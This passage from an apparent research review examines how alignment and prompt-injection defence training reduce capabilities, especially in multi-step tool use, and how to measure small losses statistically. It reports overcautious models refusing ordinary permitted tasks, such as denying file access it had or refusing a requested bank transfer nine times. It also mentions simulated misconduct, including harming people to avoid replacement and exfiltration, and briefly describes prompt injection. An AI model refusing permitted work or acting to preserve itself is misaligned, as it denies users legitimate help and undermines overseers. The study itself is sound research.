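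But alignment training could also damage a model's ability to recover from errors. If the agent that gets 98% of steps right began repairing only 20% of its errors instead of 80%, its success rate over 20 steps would fall from 92% to 72%, but a test that scores one answer at a time would show no change.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so the effect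 may matter less for current agents.

### Single-step and multi-step scores in tool-use training

Scores on short and long tasks can differ by far more than compounding errors would produce. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to call tools, using several rewards. They tested the resulting models on DepthBench, a benchmark they built from tasks that need up to six tool calls. For example, a question about the weather at the destination of the user's next flight requires one call to find the flight and another to look up the weather.

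One version of the model, trained with rewards only for correct formatting and a correct final answer, solved 94% of one-call tasks and 1% of two-call tasks. If the calls had been independent, it should have solved about 89% of the two-call tasks. The model had apparently not learned to pass the result of one call to the next. The prompt also mattered, since the untrained model solved none of the two-call tasks when given only instructions but 72% when given three solved examples.

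Kulkarni and colleagues also ran BFCL. After SFT on tool-use examples, the model's scores on two sets of single-turn calls went from 88.8% to 84.1% and from 78.5% to 79.5%. Its multi-turn score fell from 33.4% to 19.3%. The team was trying to improve tool use, so this doesn't measure the effect of alignment training, but it shows that SFT can largely preserve single-turn calls while damaging longer exchanges.

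Some single-turn tests catch such damage better than others. Another version, trained with rewards for matching a reference solution, scored 84.1% on the first set of single-turn calls but 0.4% on multi-turn tasks. It also scored 0.8% on irrelevance items, where the correct response is to make no call. Adding these items to the first set would have revealed a problem that the first set alone missed.

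### The collapse reported in The Autonomy Tax

The largest losses after alignment training come from defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Li and Zhao (2026) tested three of these defences in *The Autonomy Tax*. StruQ uses SFT and special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside data. SecAlign uses DPO to make the model prefer safe responses to attacks. Meta SecAlign, Meta's later version of SecAlign, has a separate message type for untrusted data.

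The models worked on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office files, banking, travel and Slack messages. Each model had ten steps to finish a task, and the software prompted it to try again after a refusal or an unusable command. The table shows what happened at the first step and how often the models ran out of steps.

| Base model | Defence | Refused at first step | Unusable first step | Ran out of steps |
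|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.0% | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.4% |

The models with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on 46% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the undefended models. They had seen only the task and the list of tools by then, so they could not have been reacting to suspicious data. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although the prompt had given it the tools to do so.

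Li and Zhao's abstract contrasts a timeout rate of 99% for defended models with 13% for undefended ones, but the 99% is for Mistral and the 13% is for Llama. Compared with the undefended version of the same model, SecAlign raised timeouts by 23 percentage points on Llama and 50 on Mistral. StruQ raised them by 36 points on Mistral but only 6 on Llama, a difference of six tasks that could be due to chance. Li and Zhao did not run the undefended Llama 3.1 8B on these tasks, so Meta SecAlign cannot be compared with its own base model. Its results were close to those of the undefended Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the defence did little harm.

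A model's performance on the first step was a poor predictor of whether it would finish the task. SecAlign caused almost the same share of first-step refusals in Llama and Mistral, but Llama still finished 64% of its tasks and Mistral only 1%. In one case, Mistral checked a bank balance correctly and then refused nine times in a row to make the transfer the user had asked for. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but finished 80%.

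That last figure probably exaggerates the model's recovery. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with a correct result, yet completed tasks and timeouts add up to about 100% in every row. That would mean the agents almost never finished with a wrong answer, which small models often do. Llama with StruQ also finished 41% of its tasks within two steps, although it produced a usable first action on only 23%. At least 18% of its tasks therefore seem to have ended without a successful tool call. If "completed" means "stopped before the limit", the timeout figures are still informative, but they don't measure how much correct work the agents did.

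Li and Zhao also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. The undefended models received these phrases too, but some of the defended models' later failures may be overreactions to them, so the timeout rates could be lower in ordinary use.

### Format, training data and ordinary benchmarks

A format mismatch could explain some of StruQ's failures, because its training uses XML-style tags while the testing software expected a tool name and its inputs in plain text. Li and Zhao removed the tags before reading each command and inspected the remaining failures by hand. Most were refusals, malformed commands or calls that did not match the tool's definition. Stray tags are therefore an unlikely cause, but the model may still have become less likely to use this command format. Testing it with a second format would help show whether it could still choose the right tool.

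Format cannot explain SecAlign's results, because all of its first-step failures were refusals. The training data is a more likely cause. In Li and Zhao's example of a training pair, the user asks for a file's contents, and the file includes an instruction to delete everything. The rejected response follows that instruction, while the preferred response declines to follow it but never gives the user the contents. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to refuse any request involving files. It would not learn this from pairs in which the preferred response ignored the planted instruction and finished the user's task.

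It is less clear whether an ordinary capability suite would have missed the collapse. Li and Zhao note that defences of this kind usually do well on single-turn security tests, rejecting over 90% of attacks and wrongly refusing under 5% of harmless inputs. But they publish no scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge for the models they tested. They did find one warning sign in a single-turn test, where StruQ and SecAlign raised wrongful refusals from zero to between 25% and 71% on 61 harmless technical passages containing words such as "override" and "bypass". Li and Zhao picked these passages to expose such failures, so the rates would be lower on typical text.

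*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports both ordinary benchmark scores and tool-use scores for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The defence lowered ordinary benchmark scores by at most 2.0 points, on GPQA Diamond, and raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 59.8% to 84.5%. The ordinary benchmarks correctly showed no serious damage but did not reflect the large gain in tool use. With the older SecAlign recipe, the 70B model apparently scored only 6.2% on AgentDojo, while its MMLU-Pro score of 65.4% was about two points below Meta SecAlign's. If so, a knowledge test would have shown only a modest difference between a model that completed most of the agent tasks and one that failed nearly all of them.

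### Other aligned models on tool-use tasks

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found a similar collapse with a different kind of safety training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a dataset of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful requests with multi-step tool use for harmless ones. The share of safe responses rose from 61% to 100% on AgentHarm, which tests how agents respond to harmful requests, but accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.0% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Accuracy also fell from 85.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank, an easier test that compares the model's calls with the correct ones.

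An evaluator who ran only API-Bank would have noticed a loss but underestimated its effect on multi-turn tasks. The model kept 76% of its API-Bank score and 27% of its multi-turn score. Compounding could explain the difference. If each call is 76% as likely to succeed as before, a task that needs five calls is about 25% as likely to succeed. This is only a rough check because the two tests contain different tasks. Sun, Liu and Weng attribute the losses to the model, which they say became overcautious and mostly stopped calling tools.

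AgentAlign had reported very little loss on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm. Sun, Liu and Weng argue that those tasks are easier than tasks where the agent must bring a simulated system to an exact final state. The BFCL result shows that adding harmless examples to the training data does not guarantee that agents will be both safe and useful, although the survey section of *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) presents AgentAlign's mix of refusals and harmless tool use as a way to achieve this.

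Some aligned models keep their ability on long tasks. OpenAI's model with 5% alignment data beat its matched baseline on both SWE-Bench Pro and GPQA Diamond. CapTrack found mostly stable tool use after DPO and SFT, although that training was not for alignment. The severe losses come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and from training that rewards refusal. Larger models may be more robust, but size alone does not prevent these losses if the older SecAlign recipe did reduce a 70B model to 6.2%.

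### Safety and helpfulness on ToolEmu

A low score on an agent task can also reflect caution that the developers wanted. Plaut (2026) studied this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* using ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user tells the agent to increase a patient's dose of Metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. A second model gives each run separate safety and helpfulness ratings from 0 to 3.

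Plaut used DPO to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks, and tested them on the other half. The model that rated the test runs always differed from the one that rated the training data. The table shows averages over the four models and both raters, at DPO's usual setting for how far training may move a model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
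| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Safety | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Both at once | 1.71 | 1.97 |

Safety training lowered the helpfulness score by about a quarter. Across all the training runs, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Further helpfulness training recovered little of the loss. Plaut concludes that the effects of safety training persist, but also considers that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. The table gives some support to the second explanation, since helpfulness training on its own did not raise the helpfulness score.

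Part of the drop in helpfulness comes from how ToolEmu scores runs. In one task, before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After training, it asked the user for the dose, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Most people would prefer the second response. But ToolEmu ends the run when the agent asks a question, so the agent gets no credit for work it would have done correctly after getting the answer. A benchmark with a simulated customer, such as τ-bench, would let the agent continue.

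But asking questions cannot explain the whole loss. An agent that asked a sensible question on every task would score about 2, and Llama 3.1 8B fell to 1.30 with one rater and 1.42 with the other, so it must have refused or failed some tasks outright. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Phi 4 gained 0.95 in safety and lost only 0.08 in helpfulness in one of the two set-ups. Plaut used only DPO and one benchmark, and did not run single-answer tests on the same models, so it is unknown whether such tests would have shown the losses.

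### An experiment that would settle the question

Evaluators could test the prediction by running the same checkpoints on one-step and multi-step versions of the same tasks. In the one-step version, they would give the model a correct history at each step and score only its next action. In the multi-step version, the model would start from the beginning and continue from its own actions, including any mistakes. Multiplying the one-step success rates for each task gives a predicted completion rate, which evaluators can compare with the actual rate before and after alignment training.

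Suppose a model's success rate on each step of a four-step task falls from 95% to 90%. The predicted completion rate then falls from 81% to 66%. If the aligned model completes about 66% of tasks, the one-step test was enough for the evaluators. If it completes only 30%, training has damaged an ability that only a full run tests, such as recovering from errors or using earlier results.

A third version could help identify which capability was lost by placing a failed tool call in the history and checking whether the model corrects it. Evaluators should also count refusals, malformed commands and wrong choices separately, because one-step tests may predict some of these better than others.

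DepthBench would be a good starting point because its tools run and its tasks are sorted by the number of calls they need, though it would need longer tasks to show effects over 20 steps. The one-step scorer would have to accept any action that leads to a correct result, since many tasks have several valid solutions. Evaluators would also need checkpoints from several kinds of alignment training, because one-step scores could match full-run scores after one kind but not another. Running MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and HumanEval on the same checkpoints would test the stronger claim that developers can leave tool use out of the suite.

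## Whether the alignment goal or the training recipe causes a loss

The two versions of the SecAlign defence had the same goal, yet Llama 3.3 70B apparently completed far more agent tasks with the newer one. The size of the loss therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the goal. The recipe includes the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters), the number of updates and the source of the training answers. A developer whose model scores lower after alignment training needs to know whether the goal or the recipe is responsible, because a recipe is much easier to change.

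### Three baseline models

Suppose a coding benchmark gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40% |
| Checkpoint just before alignment training | 70% |
| That checkpoint after equal further training on ordinary data | 65% |
| That checkpoint after alignment training | 64% |

The aligned model scored six points lower than the checkpoint just before it. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs this figure because it is the full loss from the training step. But it does not separate the effect of the alignment data from the effect of further training. The same amount of ordinary training lowered the score by five points, which leaves only one point for the alignment data.

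The aligned model scored 24 points higher than the raw pretrained model, so post-training as a whole improved the score. But the gains from earlier instruction tuning hide the six-point loss. Raw models also tend to need different prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable.

A model trained equally on ordinary data is the best baseline for isolating the effect of the alignment data, and the OpenAI researchers used one for their RL run. This baseline works only if the ordinary data resemble the alignment data in other respects. If another model wrote the alignment answers and people wrote the ordinary ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of the alignment goal from the effect of the answers' source. The comparison also doesn't show the five points that both models lost, so evaluators need to compare against the earlier checkpoint too.

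Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as a loss relative to the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. Kim and colleagues start from the same two models. Both studies therefore measure the loss from additional alignment training, and their baselines already include any tax from the first round.

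### Answers from another model

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents about its specification, the text that describes how it should behave and why. The model then goes through SFT on example conversations. One specification drew on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to discourage a model from harming people to avoid being replaced. With both stages, Qwen3-32B's rate of misconduct in simulated company scenarios fell from 54% to 7%.

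Li and colleagues did not report capability scores for these checkpoints, but *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026) reported some. A released checkpoint that had received only the alignment fine-tuning scored 46% on GPQA Diamond, compared with about 70% for the original Qwen3-32B.

The researchers suspected that the loss came from training on answers written by Claude Opus, including the reasoning before each answer. When a model trains on its own reasoning, it already assigns the text a high probability, so the updates to its weights can be small. Another model's reasoning contains many words and steps that the model being trained would rarely have produced, and learning to imitate them may disrupt how it reasons about other subjects.

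The first test trained Qwen3.5-4B, the student, on two traits: concern for animal welfare and a wish to keep operating. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial answers, then either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote the reasoning. The student scored about 73% to 74% on GPQA before training, 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, lowered the score no more than the student's own did, so a more capable teacher does not in itself cause the larger loss. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites also produced stronger traits than the student's, so this comparison does not hold the alignment gain constant.

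### Replay

Replay means mixing examples that exercise a model's old abilities into its new training data. The team took 9,963 of Claude's answers based on the impermanence specification and added 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to general instructions. The table compares this mixture with other recipes. Misconduct is the average of the murder and exfiltration rates.

| Training given to Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Misconduct |
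|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers based on the specification | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers, ignoring the 5% of tokens Qwen found most surprising | 63% | 4% |
| Claude's answers mixed with replay | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, replay afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in replay from the start reduced the GPQA loss from about 22 points to one, and misconduct stayed low. The model still trained on all of Claude's answers, so it could learn this behaviour without most of the original loss. Ignoring a twentieth of the tokens also recovered 15 points, which suggests that a small part of the text caused much of the loss.

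Extra training on general instructions does not explain the recovery. When the training data used Claude Sonnet's answers to the general prompts, the trained model scored 39% on GPQA, compared with 72% in the matching run that used Qwen's answers to the same prompts. Misconduct rates were 1.0% and 1.5%, respectively. The team ran this comparison only once, but a 33-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

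The last row of the table shows why capability and alignment should be measured on the same checkpoint. Replay after the alignment training restored the GPQA score, but misconduct returned to about its original level. Someone who measured only GPQA would have concluded that this recipe caused no capability loss, without seeing that the replay had mostly undone the alignment.

The midtraining stage did not appear to add to the loss, even though it meant more alignment training. In a separate evaluation, the released checkpoint with both stages scored 56.6% on GPQA and had a misconduct rate of 4.3%, while the one with fine-tuning alone scored 46.0% and had a misconduct rate of 12.3%. But with only one checkpoint of each kind, the difference could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

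Nearly all this evidence comes from GPQA. The animal-welfare experiment also included 400 questions each from MMLU and MATH. The source of the rewrites made no clear difference on MMLU, and on MATH the models lost a similar amount whoever had written the reasoning. An evaluator who used only those two tests would have concluded that the source hardly mattered. The researchers did not test coding or tool use, and they caution that replay might protect reasoning on general prompts while leaving it damaged on prompts close to the alignment data. A further control would be to train Qwen on 9,963 of Claude's answers about neutral subjects. If GPQA scores fell just as far, the specification itself would have caused almost none of the loss.

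### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, kept the training answers the same and changed the settings. Studies commonly find that SFT makes models forget far more than RL does. They repeated four such experiments with settings based on an earlier study's code, then lowered the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each update). In each experiment, the new task was either MMLU or IFEval, and the loss is the average change on five other tests. All figures are in points.

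| Model and new task | Gain, earlier settings | Other tests, earlier settings | Gain, gentler settings | Other tests, gentler settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 |

In the first experiment, the loss disappeared completely and the model learned more. In the other three, 81% to 94% of the loss disappeared, although both IFEval models gained less.

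For their main study, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool calls or questions from the US bar exam. They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, 21 combinations in all, and measured prior ability in nine categories:

- coding (HumanEval and MBPP)
- instruction following (IFEval)
- factuality (TruthfulQA)
- general knowledge (MMLU)
- common sense (HellaSwag)
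- working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande)
- mathematics (MATH)
- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (WildJailbreak)
- refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest)

They then chose the settings with the highest value of

U = (change on the new task) + (change in the average of the nine categories).

With the combined rule, the model gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 points elsewhere. That average includes a nine-point fall in instruction following, partly offset by a rise of almost six points in coding. Looking only at the first term, as developers usually do, would have added 2.2 points to the chemistry gain and 7.1 points to the average loss elsewhere.

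Adjusting the settings for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not remove every loss. The best settings raised the bar exam score by 23.3 points but lowered scores on other abilities by an average of 9.9, with drops of 19 in mathematics and 23 in instruction following. With the average loss limited to two points, the bar exam gain shrank to 7.3. Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own attempts with guidance from a copy that has seen the correct answer, gained 26.7 points on the exam and lost an average of 5.4 elsewhere. Some of the loss that remained after tuning SFT therefore came from the method, not the legal material.

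A small suite can be enough for choosing settings, but it needs tests with written answers. The researchers used the chemistry runs to pick three tests (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest). For both tool calls and the bar exam, those three led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests with written answers fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on the multiple-choice group fell by 3 to 8.

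The new tasks were skills, so the study does not show that gentler settings would teach a behaviour such as low misconduct equally well. The *Shared SFT Lessons* experiments suggest that a low learning rate does not always prevent a loss. One run updated all of Qwen3-32B's parameters at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate that removed the loss in the first experiment above, and GPQA still fell to 50.5%. Adding replay raised it to 65.2%. The two experiments used different models, data and batch sizes, so only a full search over settings could show how much of that loss gentler training would avoid.

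Thede and colleagues found that SFT did more damage than DPO even at equal learning rates, but the same learning rate may suit DPO better than SFT. A fairer comparison would tune each method separately for alignment gain and capability retention.

### Removing conflicting updates

A capability loss is an unavoidable result of an alignment goal only if every training recipe that reaches the goal causes it. If one recipe achieves the same alignment gain with a smaller loss, the difference was avoidable. Failing to find such a recipe does not prove that the loss is unavoidable, because researchers may not have tried the right one. The comparison is valid only if the alignment gains really are equal and the loss has not moved to a skill that the test suite does not measure.

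Sun and colleagues tried to find a cheaper recipe by changing the updates themselves. Training computes a gradient, the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss function fastest, and moves the model the opposite way. A safety update may also make the model worse at general tasks if the two gradients overlap. The team therefore computed gradients on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of factual ones, converted them into perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1, and removed those directions from the safety gradient g:

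g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

If g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4). For a very small step, this leaves performance on the protected examples unchanged. Real steps are larger, and the protected directions change as the model does, so the team recomputed the protected directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

The suite has four safety tests and six general ones: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA, MMLU, IFEval, HHH (choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless answer) and AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording). The table shows averages of the published scores after SFT and then DPO.

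| Model | Training | Safety tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

With projection, the alignment tax fell from 5.1 points to 1.9 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama. Average safety stayed nearly the same, but Llama refused fewer toxic requests from real conversations (46%, down from 59%) and more requests involving stereotypes (88%, up from 73%). The team published no error bars.

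Sun and colleagues' headline result is that projection raised Qwen's "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. This is the mean relative change over all ten tests, including safety. About 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, where the model's score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The rise in IFEval from 51.9% to 64.0%, almost back to the original 64.3%, is much better evidence that the method preserved an ability users would notice.

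The suite contains no coding or tool use. An appendix covers mathematics, where projection slightly raised most scores, but it gives no scores from before the safety training, so readers cannot calculate an alignment tax. The protected examples also cover subjects similar to those tested. In one DPO experiment, protecting only helpful answers left SimpleQA at 1.9%, while protecting factual answers brought it to 3.2%, close to the original 3.3%. But protection can extend to other subjects, since using only GSM8K math problems as protected examples during SFT raised SimpleQA from 0.8% to 3.4%. Coding might benefit in the same way, but the suite does not test this.

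### Selecting preference data

Kim and colleagues did not change the DPO algorithm, only which answer pairs it was trained on. They gave each pair a risk score with three parts. A pair is riskier if the model already strongly favours one of the answers, whether the better or the worse one, because training then either reinforces that preference or has to reverse it. A large difference in length also adds risk, because length can dominate the update. The third part is vocabulary overlap with general test material, which in their experiments was associated mainly with a smaller alignment gain.

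They trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and compared the result with those from training on all the pairs and from training on a random 5%. Each cell shows the average loss on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K, then the alignment gain, both in points.

| Model and goal | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 | 0.9 / 4.6 |
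| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.9 / 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.5 / 8.1 | 0.7 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

In all four cases, the selected pairs gave at least as much alignment gain as the full dataset, with a much smaller capability loss. Training on a random subset achieved 58% to 97% of that reduction in loss, so much of the original loss came from the amount of training. But the random subset also gave up some of the alignment gain, including more than half of it for Qwen on harmlessness.

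The alignment gain reflects only the probabilities a model assigns to existing answers. Two models with equal gains could still behave differently when they write their own answers, so their alignment may not have improved equally.

This suite includes a coding test, HumanEval, on which Llama trained on helpfulness lost 1.8 points with the selected pairs and 3.7 with all of them. Kim and colleagues built the vocabulary score from general-capability datasets and tuned the method's settings on held-out data, so good results on the same kinds of test are weaker evidence about skills that played no part in the design, such as tool use. A stricter trial would fix the settings first, then run BFCL's multi-turn tasks on the original model and on the models trained with all, random and selected pairs.

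## How small a loss a suite can detect

Models trained on Kim and colleagues' selected preference data lost an average of 0.1 to 0.9 points. Many suites could miss a loss ten times as large. The smallest loss a suite can distinguish from zero depends on how precise its scores are, and therefore mainly on how many items it has and how evaluators compare the model before and after training.

### The standard error of a pass rate

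A different sample of questions would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample. For a pass rate p on n independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval of p ± 1.96 × SE.

Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 problems, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6.4 points either way, from 63.6% to 76.4%. Halving its width would take four times as many problems.

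The formula makes a suite seem more sensitive than it is when items come in related groups. In the reading test DROP, for example, 9,622 questions share 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error on DROP was three times as large after allowing for this grouping. Coding problems from the same codebase and tool-use tasks set in the same shop may need a similar correction.

### A gate that lets ten-point losses through

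In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for better alignment training. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied them to an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and received its scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

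A capability gate was meant to stop the agents from making a model safer by damaging its capabilities. After each training run, a separate program tested the model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts, which took only minutes on one GPU. The gate rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the original model's interval.

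This rule can miss large losses. If the original model scores 70% on 200 questions, its confidence interval starts at 63.6%. A trained model that scores 57% barely passes, because its interval ends at 63.9% and so overlaps the original's. With 300 questions and a starting score of 60%, the rule would miss a loss of up to about 11 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put this figure at roughly 11 to 13 points.

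The reported methods caused losses close to that limit. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures, and GSM8K scores for seven, although the method for reward hacking lowered GSM8K by 10 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination. All of these methods passed the gate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". That description is fair, but it is in tension with their summary that the methods largely preserved general capability.

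The scores are in fact stronger evidence of a loss than the gate's verdict suggests. Two intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂). The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is smaller than that sum:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With 200 items per model, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is at most 5 points. A one-sided 5% test, which checks only for a fall and wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time, would flag any drop of more than 8.2 points. The five large IFEval losses and the GSM8K loss all exceed that. The study included 30 such comparisons, so one or two false alarms would be unsurprising, but six would be unusual. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they share test items and only five original models. The agents also searched for methods that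 pass the gate, which creates a separate selection problem.

### Comparing the same items

Evaluators can get a more precise answer from the same 700 items by comparing the models' answers question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the difference between their scores varies less than the scores do. Using the shares of items lost (F) and gained (BT), the standard error of the difference is

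SE(paired) = √((F + BT − (F − BT)²) / n)

Suppose a model loses 6% of 200 items and gains 4%, for a net loss of 2 points. The standard error of the paired difference is √((0.10 − 0.0004) / 200) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. If the scores were 70% and 68%, treating them as independent would give 4.6 points. The paired error is smaller because items that both models solve, or both fail, add no noise to the difference.

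A paired test would often detect the kind of loss that the gate let through. Suppose that after training, 16% of 200 items changed from right to wrong and 6% changed from wrong to right. The model's score would fall by 10 points with a standard error of 3.2 points, which puts the drop more than three standard errors from zero.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of this comparison called McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose outcome changed. If the model is no worse overall, each of these items is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. For 12 losses and 8 gains, the test calculates the probability of getting at least 12 heads in 20 tosses. That probability is 25%, so this result is weak evidence of a decline. For 32 losses and 12 gains, the probability is about 0.2%.

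The test was developed for models compressed to reduce running costs. On a suite of about 25,000 items, it clearly detected a loss of 0.79 points in one version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is also reported to have detected a loss of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model. That result is less secure because it was one of 17 comparisons and its p-value (the probability of measuring a drop at least that large if the model had lost nothing) was 2.5%.

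The team also checked that the test does not flag harmless changes. They ran the uncompressed 8B model four more times: once with the same setup, once with different software, once on a single GPU and once on another type of GPU. In each run, between 1.3% and 2.8% of items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the test found no significant decline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, called a null test. Running a null test on a capability suite would show whether false alarms are as rare as the formulas predict.

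Developers often cannot collect 25,000 coding or tool-use tasks, but they can run each task several times. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if evaluators treat the scores as independent. Pairing the scores by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's score over many answers per task lowers it to between 2 and 4.

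Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variation between a model's answers to the same question. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller calculates that averaging four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of a single model's score. More answers can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

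Another way to save compute is to remove questions whose results are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. Removing those questions cut the test set nearly in half, but the remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This shortcut is riskier for alignment training, because a model that starts refusing a certain kind of request could fail questions it had always answered correctly, and the shortened test would not include them.

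### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In the example with a net loss of 2 points, the 95% interval for the change runs from −6.4 to +2.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of six points. A smaller benchmark is more likely to show no significant difference even if the model got worse.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a new term to an existing method for unlearning, which is training that makes a model forget chosen material. Tang and Khanna tested Llama 3.2 3B with and without the term, and they print most differences along with their size in standard errors. Eight of 13 scores rose with the new term, and every difference with a published standard error was within 1.2 standard errors of zero. They conclude that the term preserved general capability. The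 last column below gives the 95% intervals implied by their figures.

| Benchmark | Change in points | Size in standard errors | Implied 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.3 | 0.59 | −0.8 to +1.4 |
| GSM8K | +1.0 | 0.53 | −2.7 to +4.6 |
| MBPP | −0.6 | 0.19 | −6.8 to +5.6 |
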